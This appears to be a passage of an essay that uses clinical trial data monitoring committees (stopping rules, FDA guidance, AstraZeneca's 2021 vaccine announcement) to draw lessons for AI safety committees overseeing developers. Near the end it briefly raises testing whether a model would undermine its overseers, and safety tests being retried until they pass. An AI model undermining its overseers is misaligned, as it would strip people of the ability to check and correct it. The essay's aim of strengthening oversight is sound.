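Choosing the rule also takes expertise, but the committee only has to do it once, before anyone knows which rule would favour the drug. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, describes an alternative by Stuart Pocock that uses the same boundary at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. If *z* were 2.5 at the second look, the committee would stop the trial under Pocock's rule and continue it under O'Brien and Fleming's. Experts can defend either rule, but a lay member only has to know which one is in the charter.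 The lay member given three time horizons for one model had no such rule to consult.

### When the committee departs from the rule

The committee does not have to stop the trial when *z* crosses a boundary. In the example, the members might notice that patients on the drug were having more strokes, or that the benefit faded after a month. Before a trial stops early because a treatment works, the FDA wants the committee and the sponsor to consider safety, how long the benefit lasts and how patients in important subgroups are doing. The committee can also recommend stopping when *z* is far from the boundary, perhaps because the trial has little chance of showing anything or because another trial has revealed a danger.

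Judgement is especially important when the drug seems to be doing harm. If 24 of the first 100 patients on the drug had died, compared with 12 of the first 100 on placebo, *z* would be about 2.2 in the direction of harm. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary at that point is 4.56, but few doctors would want to wait for *z* to reach it while patients on the drug died at twice the rate of those on placebo. The FDA notes that committees usually require less proof to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. How much less is partly an ethical question, on which a patient advocate's view should count as much as the statistician's. An AI safety committee should also be unwilling to wait for conclusive proof that a model is dangerous.

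Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that the FDA's final guidance in 2019 allowed committees' recommendations to "deviate from the anticipated algorithm", even in trials designed to change automatically as results come in. However, a committee that lowers the boundary after seeing the results can no longer claim a 5% error rate. The FDA recommends that committees write down the reasons for their recommendations, and a lay member can judge whether those reasons concern the patients or someone's impatience.

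### What researchers know about these committees

The most thorough research on how the committees work is about twenty years old. DAMOCLES, a British project, reviewed studies of the committees and of decision-making in small groups, and also ran surveys. For one of these, Clemens, Elbourne and colleagues sent a questionnaire about committee practice to 45 authors of published trials. They noted in *Data monitoring in randomized controlled trials* (2005) that there was little documented evidence of what the committees did.

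The DAMOCLES project found that data monitoring committees varied widely in structure and had little guidance. *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees* (DAMOCLES Study Group, 2005) reported a consensus that members, investigators and sponsors could usefully agree in advance on many aspects of their roles. Its model charter is still in use, for example by the PROCAP committee.

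The project mostly identified questions about size and membership. *Ethical and behavioral issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), a summary of the main report, calls for research on the committees' size and training, on how members influence one another and reach decisions, and on adding members who are not clinicians, trial specialists or statisticians. So the project did not establish that a committee of seven decides better than a committee of three, or that a patient advocate improves its decisions. The case for these committees rests more on sensible design and long use than on measured results.

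The FDA's guidance on expertise is more definite, although it is a draft that isn't in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. The FDA wants a committee to include clinicians, a biostatistician, some members who have served on such a committee before, and some who know the FDA's rules for trials. The chair should typically have both kinds of experience. The FDA also strongly encourages sponsors to consider what training members need before their first meeting. It recommends no particular size and, unlike the SEC in its rule on financial experts, lets a committee spread these skills among its members.

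### AstraZeneca's announcement of March 2021

On 22 March 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial run mainly in the United States. This means vaccinated people developed symptomatic COVID-19 at a rate 79% lower than people who got a placebo. The figure came from 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021).

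That night the trial's monitoring board wrote to the company, objecting that it had released the figure that was "the most favorable for the study" although more recent and complete data existed. The newer data put the vaccine's efficacy between 69% and 74% (Kahn, 2021, *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*). The board also told the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government agency, which within hours published a statement that the results might include outdated information.

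AstraZeneca replied that it had set the 17 February data cut-off in advance, and that the later results were consistent with those it had announced. On 25 March it released the trial's primary analysis (its main planned result), which included 49 more cases, according to the University of Oxford (2021).

| | Cases | Efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's announcement, 22 March | 141 | 79% |
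| Newer data cited by the board | Not reported | 69% to 74% |
| Primary analysis, 25 March | 190 | 76% |

Efficacy calculated from the 49 additional cases alone would be roughly two-thirds, compared with 79% before they were added and 76% after. Twice as many participants got the vaccine as the placebo, so 79% efficacy implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. The equivalent figures for the primary analysis are about 62 and 128, so about 20 of the additional cases were in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group. This rough calculation ignores how long each person was in the trial, but it shows why an older cut-off could make the vaccine look more effective.

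The company's defence had some merit. A cut-off date fixed in advance normally stops a company from choosing the most flattering moment, and 76% was above the board's range. But AstraZeneca could also have mentioned the newer data. National Geographic, citing the Washington Post, reports that the board had advised the company to do so. BloombergQuint reports that the letter stunned executives because nobody had discussed the concerns with them first. Both accounts could be true if the board gave its advice before the announcement and then wrote the letter without first contacting executives.

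The board objected to how the company had presented a good result, and a lay member could have made the same objection by comparing two percentages. Nobody disputed that the vaccine worked. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute, called it "very likely a very good vaccine".

They would have needed the second percentage, though. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* reports that the board had it because its members saw the full data before the company did. The board could also turn to a government agency, whereas OpenAI's committee has no scheduled meeting with California's attorney general. An AI safety committee could at least ask to see a developer's safety claims before publication and compare them with the latest results it has received.

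### Where the comparison breaks down

The heart trial has one main outcome, death, which is what everyone cares about. AI evaluations produce many measures, most of them stand-ins for the real danger, and experts dispute which matter. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Management can then plausibly dismiss a real alarm as false. Trial designers deal with this problem by naming a main outcome in advance, but a safety committee can't name hacking as its main concern and treat biological weapons as secondary.

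The trial also has a control group, so the committee can estimate how many patients would have died without the drug. Some AI tests can have one too. For example, testers could give half of a group of volunteers a model and the other half only a search engine, then compare how far each half gets with a difficult laboratory task. But there is no obvious control group for testing whether a model would undermine the people overseeing it.

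Developers also have no equivalent of *z* for deciding whether to release a model. A trial's statistician can calculate how much two randomly chosen groups of patients will differ by chance, and the evidence builds up because each new patient takes the same drug. Developers keep changing their models and tests, so results from last year's model can't simply be added to this year's. A developer can still set a threshold for a single test, but the thresholds in most safety policies are too vague for a lay member to compare with a score.

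Even a precise threshold would protect an AI safety committee less than it protects a trial committee, because the developer sees every score. Suppose a model's safeguards are too weak but have a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the testers can repeat the test up to five times and report the first pass, the safeguards will pass 67% of the time. A committee would therefore have to set the number of attempts as well as the threshold, and ask how many earlier versions of the model had failed.
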